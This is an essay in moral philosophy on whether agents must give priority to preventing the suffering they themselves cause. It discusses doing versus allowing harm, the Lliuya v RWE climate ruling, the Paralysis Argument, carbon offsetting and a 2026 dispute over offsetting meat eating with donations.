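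But the poisoner has as much control over the tea drinkers' deaths as over the death of the person on the path. If she drives on, that person dies, and if she brakes, the tea drinkers die. She can't change the fact that she poisoned the tea, but that isn't what she is deciding. The argument from control works better for harms the agent hasn't started yet. If you expect to hurt someone next week, you may still be able to stop yourself then, which is a reason not to hurt someone else today to prevent that harm.

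Johnson's own solution is to make constraints relative to times as well as agents, so that they forbid killing at each moment. This gives the right verdict about the surgeon, but we also need to know how the rule applies when every option involves killing someone now. Hammerton argues that deontologists who spell out their constraints end up with one of three unattractive results: a form of consequentialism with agent-relative values, a theory that gives no guidance in cases where common sense gives an answer, or a theory with an implausible principle against adding up harms to different people. In the case of Thomson's other surgeon, for example, a rule against killing now forbids both options. If we tell him to kill as few people as possible now, we have given him something to minimise, as a consequentialist would.

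Bruns avoids relativity to agents and times by starting from the victim. On his account, people have a moral status that makes it wrong to kill one person even to prevent more killings, whoever would commit them. He compares this status to a solid wall. Being unable to walk through a wall doesn't make it more important than other walls. In the same way, the person on the path need not matter more than the five drinkers, but the poisoner has no permissible way to reach the five.

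This seems the most promising explanation of the blocked road, since it doesn't require us to care about dates or moral records. But it doesn't explain the pond case, because the tea drinker and the drowning strangers all have the same status, and the poisoner can rescue either him or them without harming anybody. So someone who accepts Bruns's account needs a separate reason for setting k above 1 in rescues.

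### Two Buttons

Hanna's hardest case makes the agent responsible for both of the harms she can prevent. In Unruh's shortened version, called Two Buttons, the events happen in this order:

1. Last week, the agent did something that is now about to kill five people.
2. Five minutes ago, she pressed Button 1. This started a reaction that will save the five but kill one other person.
3. Now she can press Button 2, which would stop that reaction. The one would live, and the five would die.

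On the present-self focus, she should not have pressed Button 1, because that was like driving over the person on the path. What she should do now is less clear. The priority factor doesn't help, because it compares her own harms with unrelated ones, and both of these harms are hers. If each death counts k times as much as an unrelated one, k cancels out, and she should leave Button 2 alone because five deaths are worse than one.

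Hanna argues that deontologists would presumably require the agent to press Button 2, since it would be very odd to say that she was forbidden to start the reaction but may let it continue when she could easily stop it. Unruh admits that Hanna may be right, but thinks one can argue for the opposite verdict. On this argument, pressing Button 1 changed the situation, so the five are no longer under threat and the agent may not put them in danger again.

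Unruh doesn't think that counting lives settles the matter, because each argument could support saving the smaller number. For example, if Button 1 saved one earlier victim and endangered five new people, the argument against recreating threats would imply that the agent should let the five die rather than put the one back in danger. This seems wrong, so any ban on recreating a threat can't be very strong.

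The five may also still be in danger. Button 2 would "prevent" the saving of the five, which suggests that they have not been saved yet. If so, pressing it looks more like calling off a rescue than attacking them again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McMahan holds that someone who withdraws protection merely allows harm if she provided the protection herself and it is not yet working. If the reaction had already made the five safe, pressing Button 2 would be much more like poisoning them a second time, and Unruh's argument would be stronger.

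Hanna suggests that our intuitions about such cases depend on how close to the present the harmful act is. That would explain why the one person the agent endangered five minutes ago seems to come before the five she endangered last week. Unruh tests this by moving the acts into the future. Suppose the agent knows that she will endanger the five tomorrow and press Button 1 the day after. All she can do today is disable Button 1. If nearness mattered most, she should attend to tomorrow's threat first and leave the button working to save the five. But Unruh thinks it is intuitively permissible to disable it.

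| | Endangers the five | Endangers the one | Nearer to now | Later in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | last week | five minutes ago | the one | the one |
| Future case | tomorrow | the day after | the five | the one |

Unruh concludes that temporal order matters, not nearness, so it is more objectionable to let oneself start a new threat than to leave an earlier one uninterrupted. This still doesn't settle whether the agent should press Button 2, because order counts in favour of pressing it if doing so merely stops the later threat, but against pressing it if doing so starts a third.

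The one may seem to have the stronger complaint because, in both versions, the agent endangers him *in order to* save the five from something else she has done, rather than because of the order of her acts. To separate the two explanations, we need a case where the threats are unrelated. Suppose the poisoner put arsenic in one teapot on Monday and in another on Tuesday, and on Wednesday she has time to warn only one teapot's users. She seems to have no reason to prefer Tuesday's victims. If five people drink from Monday's teapot and one from Tuesday's, she should warn the five.

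## What counts as suffering we cause

We can apply a priority factor only if we know which suffering we caused. This is clear in the broken glass example, because you dropped the bottle in Anna's path and had nothing to do with the one in Ben's. It is less clear if you took away a plank that covered the windblown glass, left one of a thousand bottles on a crowded beach, or set off a chain of events that will injure a stranger in two hundred years.

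### What would have happened without you

The obvious test is whether the suffering would have happened without you. If "without you" means "if you had acted differently", Anna's cut and Ben's both count as yours, because you could have prevented either by shouting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of houseplants that die because nobody waters them. On a standard analysis of causation, the owner's failure to water them caused their deaths. That may be a reasonable use of the word "cause", but if we use it to decide which suffering is ours, all the suffering we could have prevented becomes ours, and there is no other preventable suffering for it to take priority over.

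Perhaps you cause someone's suffering if they would not have suffered had you never existed. Without you, Ben would still have cut his foot and Anna wouldn't have, so this test gives the right answer here. Kagan gives a counterexample. A king's younger brother squanders his inheritance and begs for food, the king refuses, and the brother starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well. By this test the king caused the starvation, but he only let his brother starve.

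The test can also excuse people who plainly do harm. In an example from the philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder, an SS officer called Franz tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed at home, or had never existed, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. The test therefore implies that Franz merely allowed the death. A priority based on this test would not apply to any torturer who could easily be replaced.

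Bennett's test, which counts how many of the agent's options would have avoided the harm, has a similar problem. Howard-Snyder imagines an assassin, Sassan, who shoots Victor while a second assassin watches, ready to shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Almost anything Sassan could have done would have ended in Victor's death, so on Bennett's test he only let Victor die, even though he fired the bullet. Bennett replied that Victor would have died a little later if Sassan had not shot him. But this reply doesn't work if the second assassin would have killed Victor at exactly the same moment.

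These tests don't distinguish between making a difference to a harm and causally contributing to it, but Unruh does. Franz contributed to a death that would have happened anyway. The king made a difference to his brother's death, but he doesn't seem to have contributed to it in the same way. Unruh thinks we have reasons against both. The priority of own harms has to depend on contribution, because your silence would make as much difference to Ben's foot as to Anna's, so we need to know what counts as contributing.

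### Being part of the sequence

Woollard, like Foot, starts from the sequence of events that leads to a harm. According to Blair's (2015) book review, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, Woollard asks whether a fact about the agent's behaviour is part of this sequence or merely a condition for it. Only "substantial" facts, those about some change or addition to the world, can be part of a sequence. Facts about what is the case are substantial, and facts about what is not the case usually aren't. You do harm if a chain of substantial facts leads all the way from your behaviour to the harm. You allow harm if your behaviour matters only through a fact that isn't substantial.

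If you push a car with someone inside and it rolls over a cliff, every step leading to the harm is something that happened, so you do harm. If the car is already rolling and you don't put a rock in its way, your behaviour matters only because there was no rock, so you allow harm. You also allow harm if you remove a rock that would have stopped the car. Removing the rock is an action, but it matters only because the rock is then absent.

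On this account, you caused Anna's cut, because you dropped the bottle, it broke on the path, and the glass cut her foot. You didn't cause Ben's cut, which depends on your behaviour only through your failure to shout. Woollard also denies that an agent causes a harm only if it would not have happened otherwise, so Franz can't excuse himself by pointing to Hans.

Some absences have to count as substantial. An actor who fails to turn up for a performance disappoints the audience, and we would say that he did this to them. Woollard counts his absence as substantial because it is contrary to our normal assumptions. Blair objects that what people are used to shouldn't matter. In a city where bombs that use up the oxygen in the air have fallen for years, suffocation no longer surprises anyone, but a person who sets off another such bomb still kills people. The objection is especially serious for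 the view that preventing the suffering we cause takes priority. If familiar absences don't count, a mill that drained a village's river would have done less harm once the droughts it caused had become normal.

Some clear cases of doing harm also involve an absence between the act and the harm. Suppose the car you push sets off a landslide, which sweeps away a rock that would have stopped the car. Woollard replies to Blair that this death would have depended on your push even if someone else had moved the rock. But stabbing a man in the heart kills him by cutting off the blood to his brain, and if his blood had stopped for some other reason, his death would not have depended on the stabbing. Woollard has another rule that might help. The absence of a barrier to harm is part of the sequence if the barrier belonged to the victim, as the man's blood did.

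### Removing a safety net

Woollard's rule about ownership also applies to enabling harm by removing a barrier to it. Two of McMahan's cases show why enabling is hard to classify. In one, a man jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter puts a net underneath and runs off to help elsewhere. The man's enemy then pulls the net away, and the man dies. In the other, your accountant misunderstands you and is about to sign away a tenth of your income, which would save lives in a poor village. You phone to stop him, and the villagers die. In both cases someone removes a barrier to death, but the enemy seems to kill, while you seem only to let people die.

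Philosophers have classified such cases in four ways.

| Removing a barrier is | The enemy takes the net | You stop the donation |
|---|---|---|
| always doing harm | doing | doing |
| always allowing harm | allowing | allowing |
| sometimes one, sometimes the other | doing | allowing |
| a third category | neither | neither |

Quinn and Bennett treat all these cases as doing harm, so they have to explain why stopping the donation doesn't seem like killing. Samuel Rickless treats them as allowing harm, and thinks the enemy's malice misleads us. If a passer-by moved the net to catch five other people, Rickless says, he would merely be allowing the first man to die. This is plausible for nets, but Jonathan Schaffer points out that in many guns the trigger works by removing a barrier. Anyone who classes every removal of a barrier as allowing harm needs to explain why shooting someone is different.

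McMahan and Woollard both distinguish between the cases. McMahan counts withdrawing your own protection as allowing harm if it has not yet taken effect, as in Two Buttons, or if it is working but needs more from you to continue. The donation was yours and had not yet helped anyone, whereas the enemy did not provide the net. Woollard's distinction depends on whether the victim owned the barrier or had a claim to it other than need.

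Suppose a plank covers the windblown glass in Ben's path, and you take it home to use as a shelf. Woollard would say that you harmed Ben if he had put the plank there to protect his feet, but that you only allowed him to be hurt if it had washed up there by chance. Even in the second case, it seems you should warn Ben before warning someone about glass you had nothing to do with.

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland's view can explain this. They say that someone enables harm if something she did was relevant to it, but no complete causal process connects her action to the harm. They think we must give up more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid merely allowing it. In an invented example, you might have to lose £1,000 rather than push the car, £300 rather than move the rock out of its way, but only £50 to put a rock there. Their book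 is about global poverty, where such a ranking affects how much the contribution principle requires. On this principle, people who contributed to a harm have a special and stronger duty to address it.

A defender of the priority could rank victims the way costs are ranked, although a ranking of costs doesn't determine whom we should help first. If k is 4 for people you harm, it might be 2 for people whose protection you removed. This middle category would also make mistakes less serious. With only two categories, whether Ben's pain counted four times or once would depend on a doubtful judgment about who owned the plank.

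### Small shares of a large harm

Many of the harms we contribute to involve thousands of other people, and each person can say that her own part made no difference. Suppose a factory dyes shirts in batches of 1,000, and the waste from each batch gives ten neighbours stomach cramps for a week. If you buy one shirt, you will almost certainly not change the number of batches. But if the factory dyes one more batch for every 1,000 shirts it sells, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that your purchase triggers a batch. Your expected contribution is therefore 10 ÷ 1,000, or 0.01 weeks of cramps, which is the average per shirt.

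This reply is convincing only if the works responds to sales in that way. If it plans its batches a year ahead and burns what it can't sell, your chance of triggering another batch may be much less than 1 in 1,000, and the average will overstate your expected harm. If you know it is waiting for a few more orders before starting a batch, your chance is much greater.

We can compare the expected harm we cause directly with other suffering. If a shirt from a clean factory costs £10 more, and a clinic can spare someone a week of similar cramps for £500, then £10 prevents 0.01 weeks of cramps when spent on the clean shirt and 0.02 weeks when given to the clinic. Buying the clean shirt is therefore better only if k is above 2, or above 4 if the works responds half as strongly to sales as we assumed.

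Expected harm does not explain every case of harm that people cause together. Suppose three men push a car over a cliff with the driver inside, and each knows that the other two could have done it without him, so no one's push has any chance of making a difference. All three pushes are still part of the sequence that kills the driver, and if one of the men could warn the driver in time, he would surely have a special reason to do so.

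If k would be 4 for someone who pushed the car alone, we might set the strength of that reason for each of the three men by dividing the extra weight of 3 among them, which would give each a k of 2. But this seems wrong, because an attacker could then weaken his duty to his victim by recruiting friends. If we don't divide the weight, someone who made a millionth of the contributions to a flood must treat its victims as if she had caused it alone, which also seems wrong. The relative size of a contribution may therefore matter, not only the number of contributors.

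### Lliuya v RWE

In *Lliuya v RWE*, German judges considered a small contribution to a possible flood. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a share of a house in the Peruvian city of Huaraz, below a glacial lake called Palcacocha. The lake burst its natural dam in 1941 and killed several thousand people. Luciano Lliuya argued that climate change was melting the glacier above the lake and could cause another flood. He sued RWE, a German energy company that has never operated in Peru (Michigan Public, 2025), for part of the cost of flood protection.

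Luciano Lliuya first put RWE's share of the world's industrial carbon dioxide emissions at 0.47 per cent, then lowered it to 0.38 per cent at the final hearing in March 2025. RWE disputed the figures. The appeal court, the Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025), calculated that 0.38 per cent of industrial emissions would be just under 0.24 per cent of all carbon dioxide emissions. According to GlobalCapital's *Climate litigation risk rises after German verdict on RWE*, the sum claimed was €17,000, or 0.47 per cent of the cost of flood defences. That implies a total cost of about €3.6 million, so a 0.38 per cent share would be about €13,700. He also wanted RWE to pay half the cost of strengthening his own house.

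RWE's lawyers replied that the city's roughly 50,000 inhabitants would share the cost of any defences. At a total cost of €3.6 million, each inhabitant would pay about €72, and RWE's original share of that would be about 34 cents. A contribution can look this small when we divide the cost among the contributors and then among the victims.

A lower court in Essen had dismissed the claim in 2016, partly because the flood risk would still exist without RWE's emissions. The appeal judges asked instead whether the danger would have been the same in its concrete form. Luciano Lliuya argued that every fraction of a degree of warming melts more ice, so the danger would have been smaller without RWE. If he was right, RWE's emissions were a necessary condition of the danger as it actually was, though not a sufficient one. This dependence matters because a smaller risk of flooding makes a real difference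 to people who live below a lake. We could also say that Victor's death "by Sassan's bullet" depended on Sassan, but describing the death that way makes no difference to Victor.

The judges also treated burning coal as an act rather than a failure to prevent a flood. They reasoned that, on the facts alleged, the emissions led to the warming and melting through physical laws, without anyone else intervening. This is close to Woollard's idea of a sequence. They distinguished the case from one in 1987, in which a forest owner could not trace acid rain to particular polluters because the damage depended on the wind. Carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere, so where it is emitted doesn't affect where the warming happens.

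German causation law also requires a contribution to be foreseeable and significant. The judges held that a large energy producer could have foreseen the warming since the mid-1960s. To decide whether RWE's share was significant, they compared it with those of other emitters. RWE ranked 23rd in a list of 81 large emitters, with about a tenth of the largest emitter's share. In 2013 it emitted about 164 million tonnes, as much as nearly 16 million Germans at the average of 10.3 tonnes a year each. The judges used this comparison to answer the worry that everyone could sue everyone else. *Haftung für globale Emissionen?* (2025), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), says the judgment doesn't make every motorist liable.

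A motorist can also cause suffering, because her exhaust mixes with RWE's emissions and warms the same air. A legal threshold protects courts from millions of tiny claims, but someone deciding whether to make a trip can count a tiny expected harm and give it little weight.

The judges thus accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for harm in another country. RWE's permits for its power stations didn't matter, because the test was whether the threatened damage to the property was unlawful. But on 28 May 2025 they dismissed the claim, because Luciano Lliuya had not shown that his house was in imminent danger. Court-appointed experts put the chance of a flood reaching it in the next 30 years at about 1 per cent, on assumptions that favoured him. The judges therefore never had to establish how much RWE had contributed to the danger. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *A German Court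 Goes Green* (2025), calls the part about liability an *obiter dictum*, a remark that wasn't needed to decide the case and doesn't bind other courts.

The Peruvian authorities could have used existing pipes to lower the lake by at least two metres, but they wanted to keep the water for drinking. The Oberlandesgericht Hamm said that it would not have held RWE responsible for that choice. This seems a reasonable way to divide responsibility between RWE and the authorities. A general rule that we never cause a harm if somebody else's choice comes in between would be harder to defend, because it implies that people who hire assassins cause no deaths.

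### The Paralysis Argument

RWE could foresee that its emissions would warm the climate, but we can't foresee most of the long-run effects of what we do. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue in *The Paralysis Argument* that anyone who thinks doing harm is especially hard to justify should therefore do as little as possible.

When you drive to the supermarket to buy milk, you slightly delay other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act has probably changed a conception if it affects the timing of 700,000 days in people's lives. A single trip may not affect that many, but it creates a significant risk of changing a conception. If it does, the different child will go on to delay other people and have children of her own. Over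 the centuries, your trip may lead to hundreds or thousands of fatal road accidents, and it may prevent about as many.

Someone who thinks all deaths count equally can let these effects cancel out. MacAskill and Mogensen use a pair of magic dice to show why others can't. Rolling the dice gains you $1 and either saves a life or kills someone, depending on the numbers. Most non-consequentialists would say that you must not roll them, because the chance of saving one person doesn't make up for the chance of killing another. But driving to the supermarket for a pint of milk is like rolling the dice many times.

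We can put this in terms of k for not starting a harm. If you expect the trip to cause N deaths and prevent N others, the deaths count as k × N and the lives saved as N. The balance against going is

k × N − N = (k − 1) × N

With k at 5 and N at only 10, this is as bad as letting 40 people die. If you stay at home, just as many people may die in unforeseeable ways, but you will only have allowed their deaths. The problem disappears if k is 1, or if the priority is only a tie-breaker, because the milk is enough to break the tie. It doesn't affect someone who gives priority only to stopping harms already under way, since after the trip there is nobody you could identify and warn. But it gets worse as k rises, and absolute priority would forbid the trip however much good it did.

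MacAskill and Mogensen think the best way to avoid concluding that we should do nothing is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the distant future, since acts aimed at this may do enough good to outweigh the harms they cause. That duty would be unwelcome to people who accept constraints on harming partly because they want morality to leave them some freedom.

*Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement* (Woollard 2010) had already given a reason to ignore many remote harms. It argues that we have to consider only harms that would stand out to someone with normal abilities thinking with reasonable care, because looking for every foreseeable harm would leave us no time to act. This excuses you from trying to work out which accidents your trip will cause. But it helps less once you have read MacAskill and Mogensen, because you then know without further thought that the trip may well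 kill people.

Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when our behaviour increases somebody's *ex ante* risk, the risk of harm before the outcome is known. As far as anyone can tell, your trip to the supermarket is as likely to save any given person as to kill her, so it doesn't increase her risk. Dropping a bottle on a path does increase the risk to people who walk there barefoot. On Luciano Lliuya's account, RWE's emissions also increased the risk to people living below the lake. Unruh can therefore accept that we may go shopping and still hold that there are special reasons against doing harms like these.

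The magic dice are a difficult case for this reply. Suppose the chances of killing and saving are equal, and everyone in the world is as likely to be the person saved as the person killed. Rolling the dice then increases nobody's risk, so under Unruh's condition we have no special reason not to roll them for $1. Some people will find that hard to accept. Others may decide that they were reluctant because they imagined a particular victim, who would have been safe if nobody had rolled the dice.

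We also have to decide what information to use to measure the risk. If we use all the facts, including facts nobody could know, the shopper's trip greatly increased the risk to the people it will kill, and the paralysis returns. If we use only what the agent knew when she acted, the woman who mistook arsenic for sugar didn't increase anyone's risk, yet Unruh thinks she should warn the tea drinker before going to the pond. A defender of the priority could instead use what the agent knows at the time of each choice. In the morning the woman had no reason to leave the powder out of the tea. By the afternoon she knows she has put a particular man in danger, whereas the shopper will never learn anything like that about her trip.

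## Whether preventing suffering elsewhere can make up for causing it

People who fly can pay a charity to plant trees that will absorb as much carbon dioxide as their share of the flight released. This is the best-known kind of offsetting, which means preventing harm elsewhere to balance harm one causes. But the money might prevent much more suffering if they gave it to a hospital. Someone with a fixed sum to give therefore has to choose between offsetting the harm she caused and preventing a larger harm she did not cause.

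### Broome's two duties

Broome (2012) argues in *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change* that a person should cancel the harm she causes. The lecture makes the same case as his book *Climate Matters* and starts by distinguishing two kinds of duty. The duty of goodness is to make the world better, and we don't owe it to anyone in particular. We owe duties of justice, including the duty not to harm, to particular people who have a right that we fulfil them.

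Broome thinks a person should offset her carbon emissions even if the same money would do more good given to charity, because otherwise she does an injustice to the people her emissions harm. He uses a rough calculation from David Frame, in which a person born in a rich country in 1950 will emit about 800 tonnes of carbon dioxide in her life, and each year of her emissions shortens other people's lives by one or two days in total. She can offset a year's emissions for a few hundred dollars. For the same money, a tuberculosis charity can cure someone who will then live years or decades longer. Broome says that if she only wanted to improve the world, she should carry on emitting and give the money to the charity.

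If the cure adds 20 years to a patient's life, or about 7,300 days, the charity does at least 3,650 times as much good as the offset. A priority factor k would have to be above 3,650 to favour offsetting, which is much higher than the poisoner cases could support. Broome would probably reject this calculation, since he treats the duty not to harm as a limit on what we may do for the greater good, not as a weight. But he also says this duty is "not unlimited", so he needs to explain why a gain this large doesn't override it. He calls the harm unjust partly because most of us emit for our own benefit. That reason doesn't apply to someone who keeps emitting so that she can give more to the charity, and Broome says he isn't addressing such people.

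*Climate Matters Pro Tanto, Does It Matter All Things Considered* argues that individuals have at best a duty to minimise injustice, not a duty to do none. If that is right, we have to weigh one injustice against another, and Broome can no longer leave all such trade-offs to the duty of goodness.

Broome considers compensating the victims instead. By one estimate, $7.40 invested now would eventually pay for the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. But the victims are spread across the world and many generations, so nobody could pay each of them what they are owed. Broome thinks offsetting is better, and his case for it depends on the claim that it is "a way to avoid harming in the first place" rather than a form of compensation.

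### When an offset prevents the harm itself

*The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, by John, Askell and Wilkinson, distinguishes four kinds of offset using the example of a man who has dropped a brick over a woman's foot. He might catch the brick in time, which would prevent the harm. If he doesn't, he might compensate her by paying her hospital bills, or he might help other people by giving to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet or to UNICEF.

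Broome thinks that offsetting emissions is like catching the brick. John and colleagues agree about a factory that filters its own chimney, but not about planting trees. The weather is so sensitive to small disturbances that releasing gas over the Atlantic in May and absorbing it in the Congo in June will change where and when storms form decades later, and therefore which people die.

In *Should I offset or should I do more good?*, Stefánsson argues that if you are going to emit, you have stronger reason to give to a malaria charity than to offset your emissions. If you break Abel's window, you owe it to him to mend it, and mending Beatrice's bicycle instead doesn't fulfil that duty. Similarly, offsets mostly benefit people other than your victims, so they can't meet a duty that you owe to each victim. He concludes that offsetting is just a way of doing good, and an inefficient one. He estimates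 that $6,000 would offset an average American's lifetime emissions and save between six months and seven years of life in total. A malaria charity could use the same money to save one or two children, each of whom would typically gain over 57 years.

Barry and Cullity (2021) had already argued that pairing a risky act with one that reduces risk sometimes makes the whole course of conduct permissible. Their reply to Stefánsson, *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, compares offsetting to shaking the bag just before a lottery draw that decides which of a hundred people suffers some harm. There is a 99 per cent chance that you have changed who suffers, but you haven't made anyone more likely to suffer. They think complaints about recklessness concern people's prospects, judged on the evidence the agent should have had, and shaking the bag doesn't change anyone's prospects.

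They illustrate this with two people whose motorboats release a toxin that endangers people downstream. Meg runs a machine that removes as much toxin from the river as her boat releases. Greg runs his machine in a different river, so he makes one town safer while making another more dangerous. Stefánsson thinks people who offset their emissions are like Greg. Barry and Cullity think they can be like Meg, because nobody can tell in advance which people the emissions will harm and which the offset will help. Unruh answered the Paralysis Argument in the same way, so anyone who relied on her answer to defend a trip to the supermarket has reason to side with Barry and Cullity.

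Unruh puts stricter conditions on offsetting a risk. She concludes that the reason against doing harm still applies unless the offset lowers the same people's risk, of the same kind of harm, at the same time. In one of her cases, a factory owner releases extra waste into a river and filters out an equal amount at the same moment, so nobody's risk rises. In another, a phone app tracks the risks that Clara imposes, such as driving after a night of drinking, and makes up for them by buying fair-trade goods or giving to charity. Clara has still endangered pedestrians, and the offset helps somebody else. Cleaning the air for people whose water you have polluted would not be enough either, even if their overall risk stayed the same.

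The condition about time is hard to meet, because people usually buy offsets after they have emitted. Barry and Cullity start from Broome's estimate that one person's lifetime emissions take about six months of life from other people in total, and assume that the gas stays in the air for 1,000 years. If each offset takes effect a year late, a thousandth of the harm remains, or about four hours of life. They suggest that convenience or enjoyment could justify a risk this small, as they do with driving. By the same arithmetic, someone who bought all her offsets in old age, after an average delay of 40 years, would still take about a week of life from other people.

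### Paying other people not to do harm

Trees remove gas from the air, but many offsets instead pay for wind farms or efficient stoves, so that somebody else emits less. Barry and Cullity think offsets that reduce other people's emissions usually fail to make one's own permissible. Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* (2024), explains why with a simplified version of their case. A man pays his neighbour Ned not to take a boat trip that would release 100 units of toxin into a river, and takes the same trip himself. The river is no dirtier than if the man had done nothing, but he has only replaced Ned's wrong with his own. This is awkward for Broome, who recommends wind farms and stoves because it is hard to ensure that trees keep their carbon out of the air permanently.

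Berkey agrees about Ned but thinks a total ban on such offsets gives the wrong answer when the man could also remove toxin from the river. Say the river already contains 1,000 units of toxin. Removing 100 units costs $100, and Ned will cancel his trip for $50. The man has three ways to offset his own 100 units.

| What he pays for | Cost | Toxin left in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Removing 100 units | $100 | 1,100 |
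| Ned's cancelled trip | $50 | 1,100 |
| Ned's cancelled trip and removing 50 units | $100 | 1,050 |

On Barry and Cullity's view, he may choose the first option but not the third, although the third is safer for everybody downstream and costs him no more. Berkey proposes instead that he must spend at least as much as full removal would cost, in whatever way best protects the people at risk, because otherwise he would profit from Ned's bad intentions. Offsets are cheap today partly because most people don't buy them, which leaves the cheapest projects available. Berkey argues that if those people are wrong not to buy offsets, we shouldn't profit from that either, and should pay far more for ours than the sellers ask.

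### Why nobody may offset an assault

A man who wants to punch a stranger can't make it permissible by first paying for street lights that will prevent ten other assaults. John and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which Marvin burns down a house with a family of six inside and then pays for fire-safety work that saves at least as many lives. They think flying and planting trees to offset the emissions has the same structure, so it is also wrong.

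Marvin's case differs from offsetting a flight in several ways, though. His donation does nothing for the family, whereas removing carbon dioxide lowers the risk for everyone whose risk the flight raised. The family's deaths are also close to certain once he lights the fire, and when a harm is certain and has a known victim, helping other people can't restore that victim's prospects. Even a gift to the family would come too late if they were already dead. The family also didn't agree to the fire. People may consent to being punched in a boxing ring, and the two towns in Greg's case might agree to share their risks, but people who aren't yet born can't agree to anything.

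| Case | Whom the offset helps | Harm if nothing offsets it | In time? | Does it make the act permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on one's own chimney | the same people | risk | yes | yes |
| Meg's machine | the same people | risk | yes | yes |
| Greg's machine | other people | risk | yes | no |
| Trees planted a year after a flight | roughly the same people | risk | mostly | disputed |
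| Street lights, then a punch | other people | near certain | no | no |

John and colleagues reply that leaving everybody's risk unchanged isn't enough. In their example, a mercenary called Carolina fires into the air so that her bullets will come down on a crowd of civilians. While the bullets are in flight, she regrets it and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd. Someone will put it on, and since she can't tell who, she has lowered each person's risk by as much as she raised it. She still seems to have acted wrongly. They argue that any principle that implies Carolina acted wrongly will also imply that carbon offsetting is wrong.

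But Carolina was trying to kill people. In a case without that intention, the organisers of a firework display know that falling debris might injure people at a bus stop, so they give everyone there a helmet. The helmets lower each person's total risk by as much as the display raises it. Holding the display then seems acceptable. Someone who takes a flight isn't trying to harm anyone either, so she is more like the organisers than like Carolina.

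John and colleagues also argue more generally that if helping other people can excuse some wrong, then presumably a bigger donation can excuse a very slightly more serious one. Wrongs range by tiny steps from a needless flight to arson, so repeating this reasoning leads to the conclusion that a large enough donation can excuse arson. A defender of carbon offsets can reply that what matters is whether the offset leaves each person's risk unchanged, not how serious the wrong is. An offset may do this for one wrong but not for another that is almost equally serious.

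### A donation that prevents ten times as much

Rosa heats her workshop with cheap coal, and the smoke will give her neighbours 100 hours of headaches this winter. For £200 she could buy clean fuel and prevent all of them. A clinic in another city could use the £200 to prevent 1,000 hours of equally bad headaches, which she has nothing to do with. She can't afford both. Clean fuel is the better choice if

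k × 100 > 1,000

so k has to be above 10.

An impartialist, for whom k is 1, would have Rosa burn the coal and pay the clinic. But he wouldn't think the donation excused the smoke. If she could work in a thick coat instead of lighting the stove, he would want her to do that and still give the £200. John and colleagues make the same point about consequentialism in general. An agent can usually donate whether or not she does the harm, so the harm still makes things worse than they could have been. The case is different if Rosa knows she will give only out of guilt about the smoke, because on some versions of consequentialism the donation then counts as a consequence of the smoke.

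Those who think each agent answers first for her own harms will ask whether the smoke has started. Anyone who accepted the verdicts about the pond with five strangers and the blocked road needs a weight k above 25 for not starting a harm. If a weight taken from deaths applies to headaches at all, they should tell Rosa to buy the clean fuel. Suppose instead that it is spring and the neighbours are still in pain from the winter's smoke. The £200 could relieve 100 hours of their pain or 1,000 hours of the patients'. If the k for stopping a harm is only a little above 5, as it may be, she should pay the clinic. So the same person could consistently tell Rosa to put her neighbours first in autumn and the clinic's patients first in spring.

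On the debt view, Rosa owes it to each of her neighbours not to make them ill. The neighbours could release her from this duty by telling her to pay the clinic, but the patients can't, however many there are. Victor Tadros, whom John and colleagues discuss, adds that two wrongdoers may sometimes have to swap victims, if each can compensate the other's victim more efficiently than his own. Each victim then still gets the compensation he was owed, but Rosa's neighbours would get nothing from her gift to the clinic.

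The duty to compensate victims may also be weaker when they are well off. *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged* accepts that people who wrong others have distinctive reasons to make amends. But it argues that saving lives from malaria can matter more than compensating victims who remain unjustly advantaged even after being wronged.

### Diet and donation

In January 2026 a dispute broke out over whether people can make up for eating meat by giving money. FarmKind, a platform that collects donations for farmed-animal charities, launched a campaign called "Forget Veganuary". Veganuary is an organisation that encourages people to try a vegan diet in January. By its own surveys (2026), about 30 million people took part that month. FarmKind hired three competitive eaters to talk about offsetting their meat with donations. Its website claimed that even a competitive eater could do at least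 as much for farmed animals as a vegan.

GB News' *Former Veganuary cheerleader quits to run meat-eating campaign* (2025) reported that FarmKind was telling people to keep eating meat. FarmKind denied this and said it wanted to reach people who weren't going to change their diet. It argued that there is a limit to how much meat a person can give up but no limit to how much good she can do by donating, and that people often abandon new diets but tend to keep up monthly donations.

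Many animal advocates objected. The Animal Turn, a podcast, complained that the campaign invites people to "outsource" their conscience, and so "monetizes" the moral conflict instead of denying it. Wrenn, in *We need veganism not charity*, saw the campaign as a sign that professional animal charities care more about their own growth than about animals. Wendy Matthews, Veganuary's chief executive, said that Veganuary had no role in shaping the campaign. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the user climatedoc called the comparison with carbon offsets misleading. Another commenter felt that the campaign was wrong on deontological grounds because it was unkind to vegans and perhaps dishonest, not because of what it implied about animals.

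The comparison with carbon is weak. Leaving aside whether a single purchase makes any difference, buying chicken leads farmers to breed more chickens, while a donation might pay for better conditions on other farms. The birds that suffer for the buyer's meals may not benefit, so she resembles Greg more than Meg. If her donation went toward persuading someone else to eat less chicken, she would be like the man who paid Ned. Unruh also distinguishes a meat eater who gives to an animal charity from people who offset risks, because the donation doesn't make his meals less likely to do harm. Those who think we must not cause such suffering in the first place will therefore say that the donation doesn't make the meals permissible, even if it prevents ten times as much suffering as they cause.

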